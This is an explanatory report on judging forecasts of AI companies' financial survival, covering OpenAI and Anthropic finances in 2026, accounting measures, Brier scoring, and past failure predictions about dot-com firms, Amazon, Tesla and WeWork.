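# How reliable are forecasts about AI companies' financial survival and industry structure?

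## What does it mean for an AI company to fail, and how is a forecast of it judged?

A forecast about an AI company's survival is a prediction that it will run out of money, sell itself, or outlast and dominate its rivals. Most of these forecasts concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. One of them, Google, can pay for its models out of its older advertising business, while OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have no such business and depend on customers and investors. Customers want to know whether a service will still exist next year. People who plan against risks from AI also care about industry structure, meaning how many companies build the most capable systems, how large a share each one has, who owns them, and how far they depend on one another.

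A checkable forecast needs an event, a date and a probability, and press coverage rarely gives all three. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes real difficulties in raising money, but "serious financial trouble" is too vague for a reader in 2028 to judge whether it happened.

### The events that people call failure

People use "fail" for at least five events. A company goes bankrupt when it seeks a court's protection from creditors it cannot pay, and it closes when it stops trading and dismisses its staff. In a forced sale, the owners sell because the company has nearly run out of cash. A company loses its independence when another company gains control of it, whether or not it was short of money. The mildest event is fundraising at a lower valuation, in which the company sells new shares for less than investors paid in the previous round but stays in business.

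Larkspur, an invented AI developer, starts with $900 million in cash and a valuation of $5 billion. Its costs grow faster than its sales, and in month 10 it raises $400 million from investors who value it at $2 billion. The managers cut spending, but too late. In month 20, with six weeks of cash left, the board sells the whole company to a cloud provider for $700 million. The new owner keeps the staff and continues to sell the model under Larkspur's name. Suppose someone had predicted on the first day that Larkspur would fail within two years.

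| Outcome | Test | Was the prediction true? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising at a lower valuation | New shares cost less than in the previous round | Yes, in month 10 |
| Forced sale | The owners sell with under three months of cash left | Yes, in month 20 |
| Loss of independence | Another company holds most of the votes | Yes, in month 20 |
| Bankruptcy | The company seeks court protection from creditors | No |
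| Closure | The company stops serving customers | No |

The first investors lost most of their money, but the customers noticed almost nothing. With a deadline of one year instead of two, only the first row of the table would be true. Serious forecasters therefore write down resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened, before they give a probability. The criteria for a forced sale need the most care because boards seldom admit they had no choice but to sell. The table's three-month test is arbitrary, but an outsider with access to the accounts could apply it.

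### Burn, losses and run-rate revenue

Forecasts of failure usually start from a company's losses, and the size of a loss depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks.

The measure closest to survival is the burn rate, the cash a company uses up per month or quarter beyond what it takes in. In its first month Larkspur spends $80 million and takes in $30 million, so its burn rate is $50 million a month. Its runway is its cash in hand divided by its burn rate, so $900 million lasts 18 months. This assumes the burn rate stays constant, and small changes in spending or revenue can alter the runway a lot. If the burn rises by $5 million every month, the money runs out before the end of month 12. If costs stay flat while revenue grows by $2 million every month, the burn falls to zero after 25 months. Larkspur has used only $650 million by then, so it never runs out of money.

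An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue, before financing items and tax. It can be larger than the burn because shares that a company gives its staff count as a cost but use no cash. It can also be smaller, because a data centre that the company buys outright takes cash immediately, while the accounts spread its cost over years. The net loss is the loss after financing items and tax, and it can include very large amounts that nobody ever pays out.

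Anthropic's results for 2026 are an extreme case. In the first nine months of the year, the company had a net loss of $104 billion, about three times its revenue of $33.24 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The loss includes a $94 billion charge for an accounting adjustment on financing agreements, according to the prospectus for its share sale, as reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of the $23.3 billion third-quarter net loss to the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes.

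A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note at current value must then book a $2 billion loss, because it owes the lender something more valuable than before. The loss involves no cash, and it grows because investors value the business more highly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the same accounting from the lender's side. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through such notes between 2023 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it reported a $12.3 billion gain, which it attributed mainly to its Anthropic stock.

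Anthropic's operating loss was far smaller. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $693 million for the first half of the year and $567 million for the third quarter, a total of $1.26 billion, or just under 4% of revenue. After the $94 billion adjustment, about $9 billion of the net loss remains for other financing items and tax.

Anthropic's cash position looks even better. Using the first version of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts cash flow for the first half at positive $3.9 billion and calculates that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. On those figures, it had used up about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding, roughly a tenth of the net loss it reported for nine months. Mowshowitz also calls Anthropic profitable, which is an overstatement,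 because it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but operating losses in the first and third.

In 2025 OpenAI also had a net loss ($60.4 billion) much larger than its operating loss ($20.9 billion), on revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributed the gap of about $40 billion to the same kind of revaluation. Anthropic therefore looks weaker than OpenAI by net loss, with $104 billion in nine months against $60.4 billion in a year, but stronger by operating loss. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Landymore, OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded all the operating losses in Anthropic's history.

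The size of that quarterly loss differs between reports. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal for an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, while the Financial Times gave $13.5 billion. The word "adjusted" almost certainly accounts for the difference. A Chinese summary of the Journal's article, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), adds that the lower figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and $10.9 billion plus $2.6 billion is $13.5 billion. Anthropic publishes an adjusted figure too, which leaves out pay in shares and also the cost of matching its employees' donations to charity. A fair comparison keeps the two versions apart:

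| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, all costs included | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | −109% | 15% |

The figures in the revenue row are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that its cloud partners make for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina explains. Anthropic's method makes a company look larger but should not change its loss in dollars, because the partner's cut is counted as a cost. Anthropic's figures are also more official. It filed them with the US securities regulator, though auditors had not yet examined the 2026 quarters, whereas OpenAI's became public through leaked documents and unnamed sources.

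Run-rate revenue, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, leaves even more room for choice. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue, but four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. Both figures can be correct, since sales were growing fast and September was the quarter's last month. The $50 billion still disappointed investors because, according to Landymore, OpenAI had given them a figure nearly $20 billion higher a month before. 金融界's *OpenAI融资遭遇“拦路虎”!200亿美元难以到位，1.25万亿美元估值遭投资者质疑* (2026) says the higher figure, about $70 billion, had circulated in the market, and attributes part of the gap to differences in how the two companies count partner sales. The accounts conflict on who was responsible for the $70 billion figure. Either way, a forecaster who mistook it for a year's sales would have started from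 a number higher than four times any completed quarter's revenue.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in early December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. Reports of the proceeds range from $81 billion to "more than $100 billion" because they include different sales. The initial sale was 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion. The banks that managed it then used their right to buy 147 million more, which brought the total in Anthropic's closing announcement (2026) to 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement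 Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives the total for both sales before expenses. About $117.6 billion of that went to the company.

Anthropic's IPO offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which was well above the $965 billion of its previous round in May but disappointed people who had expected $2 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They later fell below the offer price, as 金融界 reported on December 1. None of the failure outcomes had occurred. A fall in the share price after an offering costs shareholders money without taking any from the company.

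Anthropic's risk comes later, from the spending it has committed to. The amended prospectus lists commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models). Anthropic must pay $70 billion of this within twelve months. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line, not counting the November share sales. It also expects revenue to keep growing, but Nolan reports that growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. A runway calculated from the cash flow of early 2026 would be infinite, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic can pay for its contracts in 2030.

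OpenAI was still trying to complete a private round. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but later cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 1 that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, given investors more time to commit, and postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. One adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The reduced target does not count as fundraising at a lower valuation, because the test compares the new price with that of the last completed round, not with the company's first request.

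OpenAI's cash needs are large compared with the round. It expected to use up about $278 billion from 2026 through 2030 while its annual revenue rose from about $36 billion to about $350 billion, according to a September report that 金融界 cites. Spread evenly over five years, $278 billion is $4.6 billion a month. At that pace, $20 billion would last a little over four months, and the $11 billion already in hand would last less than two and a half. OpenAI's actual runway will differ, because it will not use cash evenly and new money adds to whatever it already holds. But it must still return to investors many times before 2030 or spend less than it plans. Its survival therefore depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it, which a single quarter's operating loss does not measure. Investors were wary of the whole sector in December, though OpenAI had raised money easily in most of the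 previous four years.

### Scoring a forecast

Such figures don't directly give a probability of bankruptcy, and two careful people may estimate different ones. Finding out whose probabilities deserve more trust requires comparing many forecasts with what happened.

Forecasts are judged partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which companies are in danger. If one company in five goes bankrupt, a forecaster who gives every company a 20% chance of bankruptcy is perfectly calibrated.

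The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose two forecasters, Inés and Tom, each estimate the probability of bankruptcy within two years for each of five companies, and only company D goes bankrupt in that time.

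| Company | Bankrupt? | Inés | Squared gap | Tom | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.49 |
| B | No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| C | No | 10% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.64 |
| D | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| E | No | 15% | 0.0225 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | **0.041** | | **0.268** |

Tom can truthfully say that he predicted company D's bankruptcy with more confidence than Inés. But his overall score was worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% to every question. His probabilities add up to three expected bankruptcies, and there was only one. Pundits who are famous for one correct prediction often have a record like Tom's, which becomes clear only when their forecasts for the surviving companies are scored too.

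Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q. The expected score is then p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. If the score used the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would expect a better score from stating zero.

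These methods can't settle an argument about one company. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 5% chance of bankruptcy within a year, and it goes bankrupt. The forecast scores 0.90, which is very poor, but it may still have been right, since an event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty. Among twenty unrelated companies with a true risk of 5% each, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes bankrupt, and a forecaster who had given that company 5% would seem wrong despite having estimated the risk correctly.

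The bankruptcy is evidence for the pessimists' view, because it is ten times as likely if the true risk was 50% as it is if the true risk was 5%. How far an observer should move towards that view depends on how good the reasons for the 5% estimate were. Survival is much weaker evidence, since it is only 1.9 times as likely under a 5% risk as under a 50% one, so an AI company's survival through 2027 would not refute a forecast that gave it even odds.

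Probabilities can be tested against a long record of forecasts, though not against a single case. If someone gives 5% to each of forty companies, about two should go bankrupt. If the 5% estimates were right, six or more bankruptcies would occur in only about one in seventy such records, so a forecaster with that result very probably set the probabilities too low. This calculation assumes that the companies' fates are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers because they draw on the same investors, and one company's bad news can raise the cost of money for the next. Landymore relays a Financial Times report in which someone who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that Anthropic's listing had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else. Six bankruptcies in a single bad year may therefore result from one shock, and they are much weaker evidence against the forecaster than six spread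 over a decade.

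## How accurate were past predictions that technology companies would fail?

On March 20, 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq stock index peaked, the American financial weekly Barron's ranked 207 internet companies by how soon each would run out of cash. In the accompanying article, *Burning Up*, Willoughby (2000) predicted that at least 51 of them would run out within 12 months. Willoughby expected that many would fail to raise more money and would have to sell to stronger rivals or close. Unlike most warnings about the dot-com boom, this one named companies and set a deadline, so readers can check it against what happened.

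### How the list was made

Pegasus Research International, a firm that evaluated internet stocks, estimated each company's runway by dividing its cash at the end of 1999 by its operating loss, which Pegasus used in place of the burn rate. It assumed that each company would keep earning and spending at the rate of the fourth quarter of 1999.

Amazon, then an online shop with large losses, held $706 million in cash and securities at the end of 1999, according to *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, a report from the investment bank Lehman Brothers (Suria, Tung and Kim, 2001). Pegasus estimated that Amazon's cash would last 10.08 months, according to E-Commerce Times' *Honeymoon Over for E-Commerce Pure-Plays*. Pegasus must therefore have assumed that Amazon was losing about $70 million a month.

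Barron's headline count of 51 companies with less than a year of cash is slightly uncertain. E-Commerce Times counted 60, and Barron's later gave 59 for the same quarter. The ranking fits 51 better, because the toy shop eToys was 49th with 11.36 months of cash left.

Analysts and companies attacked the method within a day. Henry Blodget, the senior internet analyst at Merrill Lynch, agreed that most internet companies would fail or merge. But in a note quoted in Internet News' *Net Stocks Take Dive*, he objected that an operating loss can differ widely from the cash a company uses up, that some companies had lost more in the fourth quarter than they would lose later, and that many had raised new money since December.

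Amazon's later results support the point about the fourth quarter. Its operating loss, before amortisation and merger costs, fell from $175 million in that quarter to $99 million in the next. New investment also mattered. VerticalNet, which ran online marketplaces for businesses, ranked fifth even though Microsoft was investing $100 million in it. The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash* reported that the music shop CDNow, ranked second with less than a month of cash, said an investment from Time Warner and Sony would last at least six months. In Internet News' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention*, Pegasus founder Greg Kyle responded to critics that the study looked at only one factor among several.

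Pegasus repeated the exercise with each quarter's accounts. The June figures come from Barron's own follow-up, Willoughby's *Up In Smoke*. The October figures come from Olavsrud (2000), *Internet Companies Rapidly Consuming Cash*. Barron's published the last update on January 8, 2001, and Reuters (2001) reported its main findings.

| Published | Accounts used | Companies using up cash | Expected to run out within about a year |
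|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Fourth quarter of 1999 | About 153 of 207 | 51 |
| June 2000 | First quarter of 2000 | 227 | 66 |
| October 2000 | Second quarter of 2000 | 273 of 339 | 86 |
| January 2001 | Third quarter of 2000 | Not given, out of 335 | More than a third of listed internet companies |

The total grew partly because Pegasus kept adding companies. Individual forecasts changed much more than the totals. The Register (2000) reported that the June update gave Amazon 35 months before it ran out of cash, up from 10 in March, and gave the clothing shop Bluefly about three days. Bluefly was still in business in January 2001. The top 15 companies in the January update should have run out of cash by then, but many had borrowed or found new investors, which Barron's called "evasive action".

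### What happened to thirteen of the companies

Thirteen of the 51 companies, about a quarter, are easy to trace. They include the most prominent names on the list.

CDNow's planned merger with Columbia House, a mail-order record seller, in a deal worth more than $300 million, collapsed. In July 2000 it agreed to sell itself to the German media group Bertelsmann for $117 million, according to CNNfn's *Bertelsmann buys CDNow* (2000). Knowledge at Wharton's *The Beat Goes On at CDNow as Most Investors Take a Beating* reported that the company said it would otherwise have run out of cash in September. So CDNow's claim in March that it had six months of cash was about right, and Barron's figure of less than one month was wrong. The sale still meets the test for a forced sale, because CDNow had under three months of cash left when it agreed to the deal.

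The online grocer Peapod had $3 million left in March 2000, after investors backed out of a $120 million financing. In April, the Dutch retailer Ahold agreed to invest $73 million for a majority stake, according to CNNfn's *Ahold puts $73M in Peapod* (2000). Ahold (2001) later offered about $35 million for the remaining 42%. Peapod was forced to sell control in the April deal, but it went on delivering groceries.

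Three of the thirteen went bankrupt before the deadline of March 20, 2001. The broadband company NorthPoint filed for bankruptcy in January 2001 and shut its network in March, as Internet News' *NorthPoint Officially Shuts Network* (2001) reported. CyberCash, which processed online payments, filed on March 2, although its chief executive had told Barron's in June 2000, "We certainly have no intention of running out of cash".

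The third was eToys. CNNfn's *EToys files for bankruptcy* (2001) reported on February 26 that the company would seek court protection and close, with debts of $247 million. It filed in March. Eleven months and six days before the announcement, Willoughby had written that eToys had enough cash for 11 more months. The close match was partly luck, because Pegasus had used the balance sheet of December 31, 1999, and 11.36 months from that date would have ended in early December 2000.

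Four other companies failed after the deadline. Pilot Network Services, a computer security company that was first on the list, closed on April 25, 2001, five weeks after the deadline, and abandoned 200 customers (Berinato, *What You Can Do If Your Security Vendor Fails*). The electronics retailer Egghead filed for bankruptcy in August 2001 (Olavsrud, 2001, *Egghead.com Files for Bankruptcy, Plans to Sell Assets*). The health website drkoop.com had three months of cash in March 2000, and that July it was described as near its final days (Los Angeles Times, *Resignations, Money Woes Signal End for Drkoop.com*). It closed 17 months later (Digital Health, 2001, *Dr Koop Lifecare files for Bankruptcy*). Beyond.com, which sold software, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 (Cox, 2002, *Beyond.com*).

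| Company | Rank | Outcome | Bankrupt or closed by March 20, 2001? | Bankrupt, closed or forced to sell by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Network Services | 1 | Closed in April 2001 | No | No |
| CDNow | 2 | Sold to Bertelsmann in July 2000 | No | Yes |
| Secure Computing | 3 | Survived until McAfee bought it in 2008 | No | No |
| Peapod | 4 | Agreed in April 2000 to sell control to Ahold | No | Yes |
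| VerticalNet | 5 | Survived until BravoSolution bought it in 2008 | No | No |
| drkoop.com | 7 | Closed in December 2001 | No | No |
| Medscape | 9 | Agreed to a merger before the list appeared | No | No |
| Egghead | 17 | Bankrupt in August 2001 | No | No |
| CyberCash | 22 | Bankrupt in March 2001 | Yes | Yes |
| Beyond.com | 29 | Bankrupt in January 2002 | No | No |
| NorthPoint | 40 | Bankrupt in January 2001 | Yes | Yes |
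| Amazon | 45 | Survived | No | No |
| eToys | 49 | Bankrupt in March 2001 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **3 of 13** | **5 of 13** |

The list was right about 23% of these companies if only bankruptcy and closure count, and about 38% if forced sales count too. The wider test is closer to Willoughby's prediction, which was that many companies would sell themselves. Medscape, a medical news site, doesn't count because it had already publicly agreed to a merger worth $733 million in shares, so predicting its sale deserves no credit. Including it would raise the number of correct predictions under the wider test to six.

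Barron's gave no probabilities. If its "will" means 100%, its Brier score is 0.77 on the narrow test and 0.62 on the wider one. Answering 50% for every company would have scored better, at 0.25. Reading "will" as 100% is harsh, but readers of a headline about companies running out of cash may well have done so.

Pegasus was much better at identifying weak companies than at predicting when they would fail. By the end of January 2002, after the original deadline, seven of the thirteen companies had gone bankrupt or closed, or nine counting forced sales. Only Amazon, Secure Computing and VerticalNet survived as independent companies.

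These scores come from a partial, non-random sample. Bankruptcies get more press coverage than quiet recoveries, so the companies that are easy to trace probably failed more often than the rest of the list. Even if the thirteen were a random draw, the true share of bankruptcies and closures among all 51 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 54%. A proper test would also compare the 51 with the other 156 companies, some of which also failed within the year. The internet provider ZipLink, ranked 73rd, and the gardening shop garden.com, ranked 80th, both closed in November 2000.

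Both companies were listed on Downside's *Deathwatch*, a website that applied similar arithmetic to more than 100 companies and gave each a "death date". ZipLink closed one day after its date. The site's date for eToys was April 1, 2001, and the company planned to end all operations by April 6, according to Deseret News' *Internet toy retailer eToys files for bankruptcy, closes Web site*. Both forecasts used accounts from September 2000, so they covered only a few months.

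But Downside also predicted that Amazon would fail by July 2001 and the travel site Priceline by March 2001. Priceline objected strongly to being listed. Its loss was misleading because it came from writing off a large investment, which used no cash. Anthropic's net loss in 2026 was misleading for the same reason. Priceline survived and is now Booking Holdings.

### Amazon in 2000

Barron's had already attacked Amazon in May 1999, when its cover showed founder Jeff Bezos's face on a cartoon bomb under the title "Amazon.bomb". According to Commoncog's *How Amazon Survived the Dotcom Bust*, the article described Bezos as "just another middleman". It criticized the business more than it predicted that Amazon would run out of cash, whereas the March 2000 ranking was specific enough to test.

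By the time the ranking appeared, its figure for Amazon was out of date. Amazon's finance chief, Warren Jenson, had wanted more cash in reserve in case nervous suppliers demanded faster payment. In February 2000 the company sold €690 million of convertible bonds to European investors at an interest rate of 6.9%. Willoughby mentioned the sale (as $690 million) and estimated that it gave Amazon enough cash to last 21 months. Brad Stone, whose book on Amazon is a source for Commoncog, concluded that Amazon could not have completed the sale three weeks later, and that without it the company would "almost certainly have faced the prospect of insolvency" within a year.

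In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a convertible bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, called Amazon's credit "extremely weak and deteriorating". Over 13 quarters, the company had raised 95 cents from investors for every dollar of revenue. An Amazon spokesman called Suria's report "pure hogwash". Richtmyer (2000), in *Street eyes Amazon's credit*, reported that Amazon's shares fell more than 19% on the day of Suria's warning, and that its bonds due in 2009 fell from about $75 to $58.

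People disagreed at the time about what Suria had predicted. Bezos told an audience that Suria had forecast that Amazon would run out of cash by about December, according to E-Commerce Times' *Angry Bezos Blasts Analyst Report*. In February 2001, the BBC reported, Amazon said Suria had "missed by $1.1bn" because it had ended 2000 with that much in cash and securities. But Suria and colleagues said the June warning was about liquidity problems in the first half of 2001. Commoncog gives a third version, in which Amazon would run out of cash within four quarters unless it raised more or cut its spending sharply. Only the first version had clearly failed by the end of 2000, and written criteria for judging the forecast would have prevented the dispute.

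Suria's second report, in February 2001, looked past the cash balance. It concentrated on working capital, which is what a company owns in cash, stock and other short-term assets minus the bills it must soon pay. Amazon's cash and securities had grown slightly since March 2000, but its short-term debts had grown by 72%. Its working capital had therefore fallen from $704 million to $386 million. Suria and colleagues expected the company to use up $440 million in 2001:

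- $140 million in operating losses
- $130 million in interest
- $120 million for equipment and buildings
- $50 million for closing facilities and dismissing staff

The main danger in this account was that suppliers would demand faster payment. Amazon usually paid them about 90 days after delivery, while customers paid at once. If Amazon received a book for which it owed $8 and sold it 30 days later for $10, it would have the customer's $10 for 60 days before it had to pay the publisher. If the publisher demanded payment on delivery, Amazon would have to find the $8 a month before the sale. Amazon owed its suppliers $485 million at the end of 2000, so if they had halved the time it had to pay, it would have needed roughly $240 million in cash.

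Suria and colleagues thought Amazon's suppliers would start to demand faster payment once its working capital fell below $100 million, which they expected by the end of June 2001. On that assumption, they forecast that Amazon would end the year with $125 million in cash and securities, down from $1.1 billion. About a third of the fall would come from paying suppliers and other creditors sooner. But they had "very little confidence in the numbers six months out", and they listed what could prove them wrong, including an end to operating losses and new money from partners.

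The suppliers did not tighten their terms. After the first report, Jenson, Bezos and Amazon's treasurer had flown around the country to reassure them. In January 2001 Amazon announced that it would cut about 15% of its staff, and later that year the internet provider AOL invested $100 million in the company. Amazon made its first quarterly net profit in the last quarter of 2001 and ended the year with about $1 billion in cash and securities.

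Suria was right that Amazon depended on its suppliers' patience, but wrong about how they would behave. An outsider couldn't have known in advance what the suppliers would do, so it was reasonable in 2000 to think Amazon had a substantial chance of failing.

### Later predictions about Tesla, Uber and WeWork

*The coming unicorn bust* (Lashinsky, 2015) applied the lesson of "Burning Up" to private start-ups valued at over $1 billion. It predicted that they would fall for the same reason as the dot-coms, their burn rates, and that the fall would be "every bit as dramatic". The forecast had no deadline, and it was also harder to test company by company because private companies seldom publish how much cash they use. Uber and WeWork were both in the group, and their fates differed.

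Hubert Horan, a transport consultant, argued from 2016 that Uber could not earn lasting profits in a competitive market. His forecast could look right for many years because Uber lost money on its operations every year until 2023, when it reported its first annual operating profit. Investors kept it in business until then, including those who bought $8 billion of shares when it listed in 2019. Treating Horan's argument as a forecast of bankruptcy would have overlooked how long investors were willing to fund the losses.

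Predictions that WeWork, which rented out office space, would fail were eventually right. The company abandoned its planned stock-market listing in September 2019, and newspapers soon reported that it could run out of cash within weeks. SoftBank, its largest investor, rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion, down from $47 billion that January. WeWork did not file for bankruptcy until November 2023, three months after warning investors of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business. A prediction in October 2019 that WeWork would go bankrupt was therefore correct only if it allowed more than four years.

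Bloomberg made a forecast about Tesla, a listed company, that was even more exact than those of Pegasus. In November 2017 it calculated that the carmaker was using up about $8,000 a minute and, at that pace, would run out of cash on August 6, 2018. Tesla still had more than $2 billion that summer and made a profit in the third quarter. A constant burn rate was a poor assumption because Tesla was then spending heavily to start production of a new car, the Model 3, which brought in revenue only later. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2020 that the company had been about a month from bankruptcy while it was increasing production of the Model 3.

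### Which predictions people remember

People still mock the warnings about Amazon because it became one of the largest companies in the world. Hardly anyone mentions Secure Computing, which also survived after appearing on the Barron's list, or the correct forecasts about Beyond.com and CyberCash. Readers who judge pessimists by the famous cases will see mostly mistakes, because a company has to survive to become that famous.

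A forecaster can also look more accurate when people cite only the successful predictions. Lashinsky called the Barron's study prescient and named drkoop.com and CDNow among the companies it had picked out, but not Amazon. Amazon and eToys were four places apart on the same list, which can look foolish or brilliant depending on which of the two someone cites.

Single quotations are even less reliable. In March 2000 Michael Wolff, who wrote the bestseller *Burn Rate*, told Internet News it was "an extreme view" that funding would suddenly dry up. By December Wolff expected there to be no internet industry by the end of 2001, according to Mail & Guardian's *Will dot-coms hit the wall in 2001?* (2000). Both forecasts were wrong, in opposite directions, so quoting only one would misrepresent Wolff's judgement.

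### Warnings that change the outcome

A published forecast that a money-losing company will run out of cash can help to cause the shortage by reducing investors' confidence. Scott Sipprelle, an investor whom Willoughby quoted in the first article, said that the burn rate matters only once "the stock price comes unglued". If the forecast pushes the share price down, the company must sell more new shares to raise the same amount of money.

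Share prices did fall after the Barron's articles. On the day of the first, CDNow lost almost 17%, drkoop.com nearly 16% and Secure Computing 14%. An index of internet stocks fell 5.4% the same day, so part of the drop was shared across the sector. The June follow-up provides better evidence that the articles affected prices. Shread (2000), in *DoubleClick, Barron's Send Net Stocks Lower*, reported that the same index fell only about 1% that day and that the Nasdaq rose slightly. Yet the banking software company Netzee, which the article had ranked third, lost 24%, and Bluefly, ranked fifth, lost 23%.

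In Willoughby's follow-up, Netzee's finance chief told Barron's that the first article had caused "untold nightmares" because the company couldn't find analysts who understood it. Netzee wasn't among the 207 companies in the March ranking, so the complaint suggests that the article also hurt companies that weren't on the list. Netzee also had a $15 million credit line from a large shareholder, which the Pegasus method ignored.

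But the article also attracted some investors. Tim DeMello, the founder of the online grocer Streamline, said that some investment firms had used it as a "shopping list". Within days, at least nine firms that Streamline had never met faxed it offers of money. The terms were "really onerous, ridiculous", and the venture capital firms that had flown out to see the company four months earlier no longer took its calls.

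The article also changed behaviour more widely. Jon Flint, a venture capitalist, told Barron's that since it appeared, private investors had refused to buy into companies without enough cash for at least 15 months, unless they could show significant progress by then. A rule like that can help cause the failures that were forecast, because a company with 11 months of cash can no longer raise more. But it also gives managers a strong reason to cut spending early. PlanetRx, an online pharmacy, promised to reduce its burn rate by up to 20%. Amazon responded to Suria's warning by touring its suppliers, which made the supplier squeeze he feared less likely.

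This evidence does not show that Barron's caused the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq had already peaked and Peapod's investors had already withdrawn when the article appeared, and interest rates had been rising since the previous June. The evidence from the companies is also anecdotal, and managers short of money have an obvious motive to blame the press. The articles probably brought forward some failures and prevented others, but the number of each is unknown.

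Predictions of failure are harder to score because they can influence the outcome. A warning can prompt a company to save itself, which makes a sound forecast look wrong. It can also scare off investors and help cause the failure, which makes even a careless forecast look right. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by adding a condition, such as "unless it raises $100 million by June", and scoring the forecast only if the company doesn't raise the money. But customers and investors in CDNow or Peapod mainly needed to know whether anyone would provide the money, so a useful forecast has to give a probability for that as well.

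## What became of predictions that AI companies would run out of money?

Writers have predicted OpenAI's bankruptcy since the summer of 2023, less than a year after it released ChatGPT. None of the five failure outcomes had happened to the company by December 2026. Several of the best-known warnings were originally about how much money OpenAI would need, and became forecasts of bankruptcy only when other outlets repeated them, so the original warnings weren't necessarily wrong.

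### The claim that OpenAI could go bankrupt by the end of 2024

In August 2023 Analytics India Magazine, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI might go bankrupt by the end of 2024. *OpenAI might go bankrupt by end of 2024* (Dixit, 2023) summarized the magazine's reasons: ChatGPT cost about $700,000 a day to run, traffic to its website had fallen 12% in July, and companies could adapt free open-source models instead of paying OpenAI. According to Business Standard, the magazine thought Microsoft's $10 billion investment was "possibly keeping the company afloat" and OpenAI's target of $1 billion in revenue for 2024 was "a long shot".

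These figures did not support the conclusion. At $700,000 a day, ChatGPT cost about $256 million a year to run, so $10 billion would have covered 39 years. OpenAI had other costs, and Microsoft did not pay the whole sum at once, but the company could have run out of money in 16 months only if its costs rose steeply or Microsoft withdrew.

Costs rose steeply. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, roughly nine times the $540 million loss that the 2023 articles cited. Its revenue, at about $3.7 billion, was also far higher than the magazine expected. OpenAI's losses were larger than the magazine estimated, which should have made bankruptcy more likely than it thought, but the company survived because investors covered them.

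The original claim that OpenAI would go bankrupt was conditional on its funding, but three headlines omitted the condition. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Likely To Go Bankrupt By 2024* (2023) gave it only in the text, as "if it doesn't get more funding soon". Arabian Business' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI to go bankrupt in 2024* also left "likely" out of its headline. gHacks' *Expect to see a ChatGPT bankruptcy in 2024* (2023) had the most confident headline, but its text called bankruptcy only "increasingly plausible, unless substantial funding is secured".

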